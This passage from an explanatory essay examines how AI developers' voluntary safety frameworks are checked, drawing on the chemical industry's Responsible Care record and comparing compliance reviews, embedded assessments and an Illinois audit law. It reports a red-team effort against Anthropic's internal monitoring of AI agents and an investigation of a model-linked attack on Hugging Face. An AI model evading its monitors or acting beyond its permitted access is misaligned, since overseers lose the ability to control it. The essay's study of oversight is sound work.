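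The charge that Anthropic led others to retreat is weaker. Before Anthropic's change, the version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 already allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model, and OpenAI's 2025 framework left room to adjust requirements if a competitor acted differently. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, and contrast this with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

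Anthropic has a stake in its argument about competition because it benefits from being released from a burdensome promise. But the argument follows from the same incentives as the example of the five companies. If competition prevents any company from adopting the strongest safeguards alone, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them. That is awkward for Anthropic, whose efforts to win stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning called for, according to Williams and Freund. They add that it could have promised more by itself with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

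### A test from the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation than AI developers do. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984 damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere, the main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt common codes on matters such as pollution and safety. All members shared the benefit of a better reputation, so each had a reason to leave the work to the others.

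In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They compared members with non-members using the emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted by how toxic the chemicals were, and allowed for each factory's size and type of business. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties for companies that don't do their part.

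The companies chose whether to join, so the study doesn't prove that membership slowed anyone down. But it does show that it is risky to judge a programme by its members' published policies. A survey of those policies might well have ranked the members of Responsible Care above other chemical companies, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum outscored other AI companies on the White House pledges.

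King and Lenox could compare how members and non-members actually performed because both had to report the same emissions. AI has no comparable measure. The law requires developers to report some incidents, but a company that monitors its models closely will find more of them, so a high count could reflect careful monitoring. Outsiders therefore need some way to examine what developers do internally.

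### Three ways to check

In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer might interview staff, read internal records and check whether the right person signed each decision. Homewood's team expected the reviews to improve compliance and reassure staff and the public, but also warned of costs, security risks and damage to a company's reputation.

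Some companies have promised outside reviews of whether they follow their own policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provided for one about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its main procedures. G42 has committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. By contrast, the Seoul commitments, as published by the UK government, only require a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its adherence, so a company could comply by stating that none are.

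*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments as giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually in the company's own offices. In the first one, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. A review of paperwork would probably have shown only that the monitoring system existed.

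The second assessment showed how much these assessments depend on access. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

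Charnock and colleagues recommend making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and serious concerns would go to its board or another oversight body. Williams and Freund, who analysed Anthropic, are part of this group, so its support for outside scrutiny is not independent of their analysis.

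The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, but these promises are voluntary too. Charnock and colleagues cite inspectors in nuclear power and banking as precedents, but those inspectors have a legal right to enter. An evaluator at an AI company works there by invitation and may want to be invited back, and the company can narrow the scope or end the arrangement if the findings are embarrassing.

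Illinois removes that choice for outside audits, which SB 315 requires every year from 2028. The law calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues), so the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework.

Whether developers keep to voluntary standards is a question about procedure. Suppose a framework requires a biology test before each release and extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80%. The testers use poor prompts, the model scores 78%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. With better prompts, the model would have scored 88%. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score and obtained the right signature, so the company passes. An auditor could object if the framework required a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, but the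 company decides whether to include that requirement.

| | Compliance review | Embedded assessment | Illinois audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it checks | Whether the company followed its framework | How internal systems and safeguards work in practice | Whether the company met the law's requirements, including those on its framework |
| Who decides that it takes place | The company | The company | The state |
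| How often | About yearly at Anthropic | Short pilots in 2026; researchers recommend continuous access | Yearly |
| What it could easily miss | A weak test that staff ran correctly | Problems outside the agreed scope | A weak test that staff ran correctly |

The Illinois audit could still catch many broken commitments. If a large developer promised to publish its evaluation results and then released a model without them, as xAI did with Grok 4, an auditor should notice, and the company could not cancel the audit to avoid the finding. But a framework full of things the company "may" do gives an auditor little to check, so the audit also gives developers a reason to make vague promises.

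An audit and an embedded assessment would work better together than either would alone. The auditor can establish that the company ran its monitoring system on every day it promised to, and the embedded evaluator can try to get past the system. If the evaluator succeeds, the safeguard doesn't work, even though the company kept its promise to run it.
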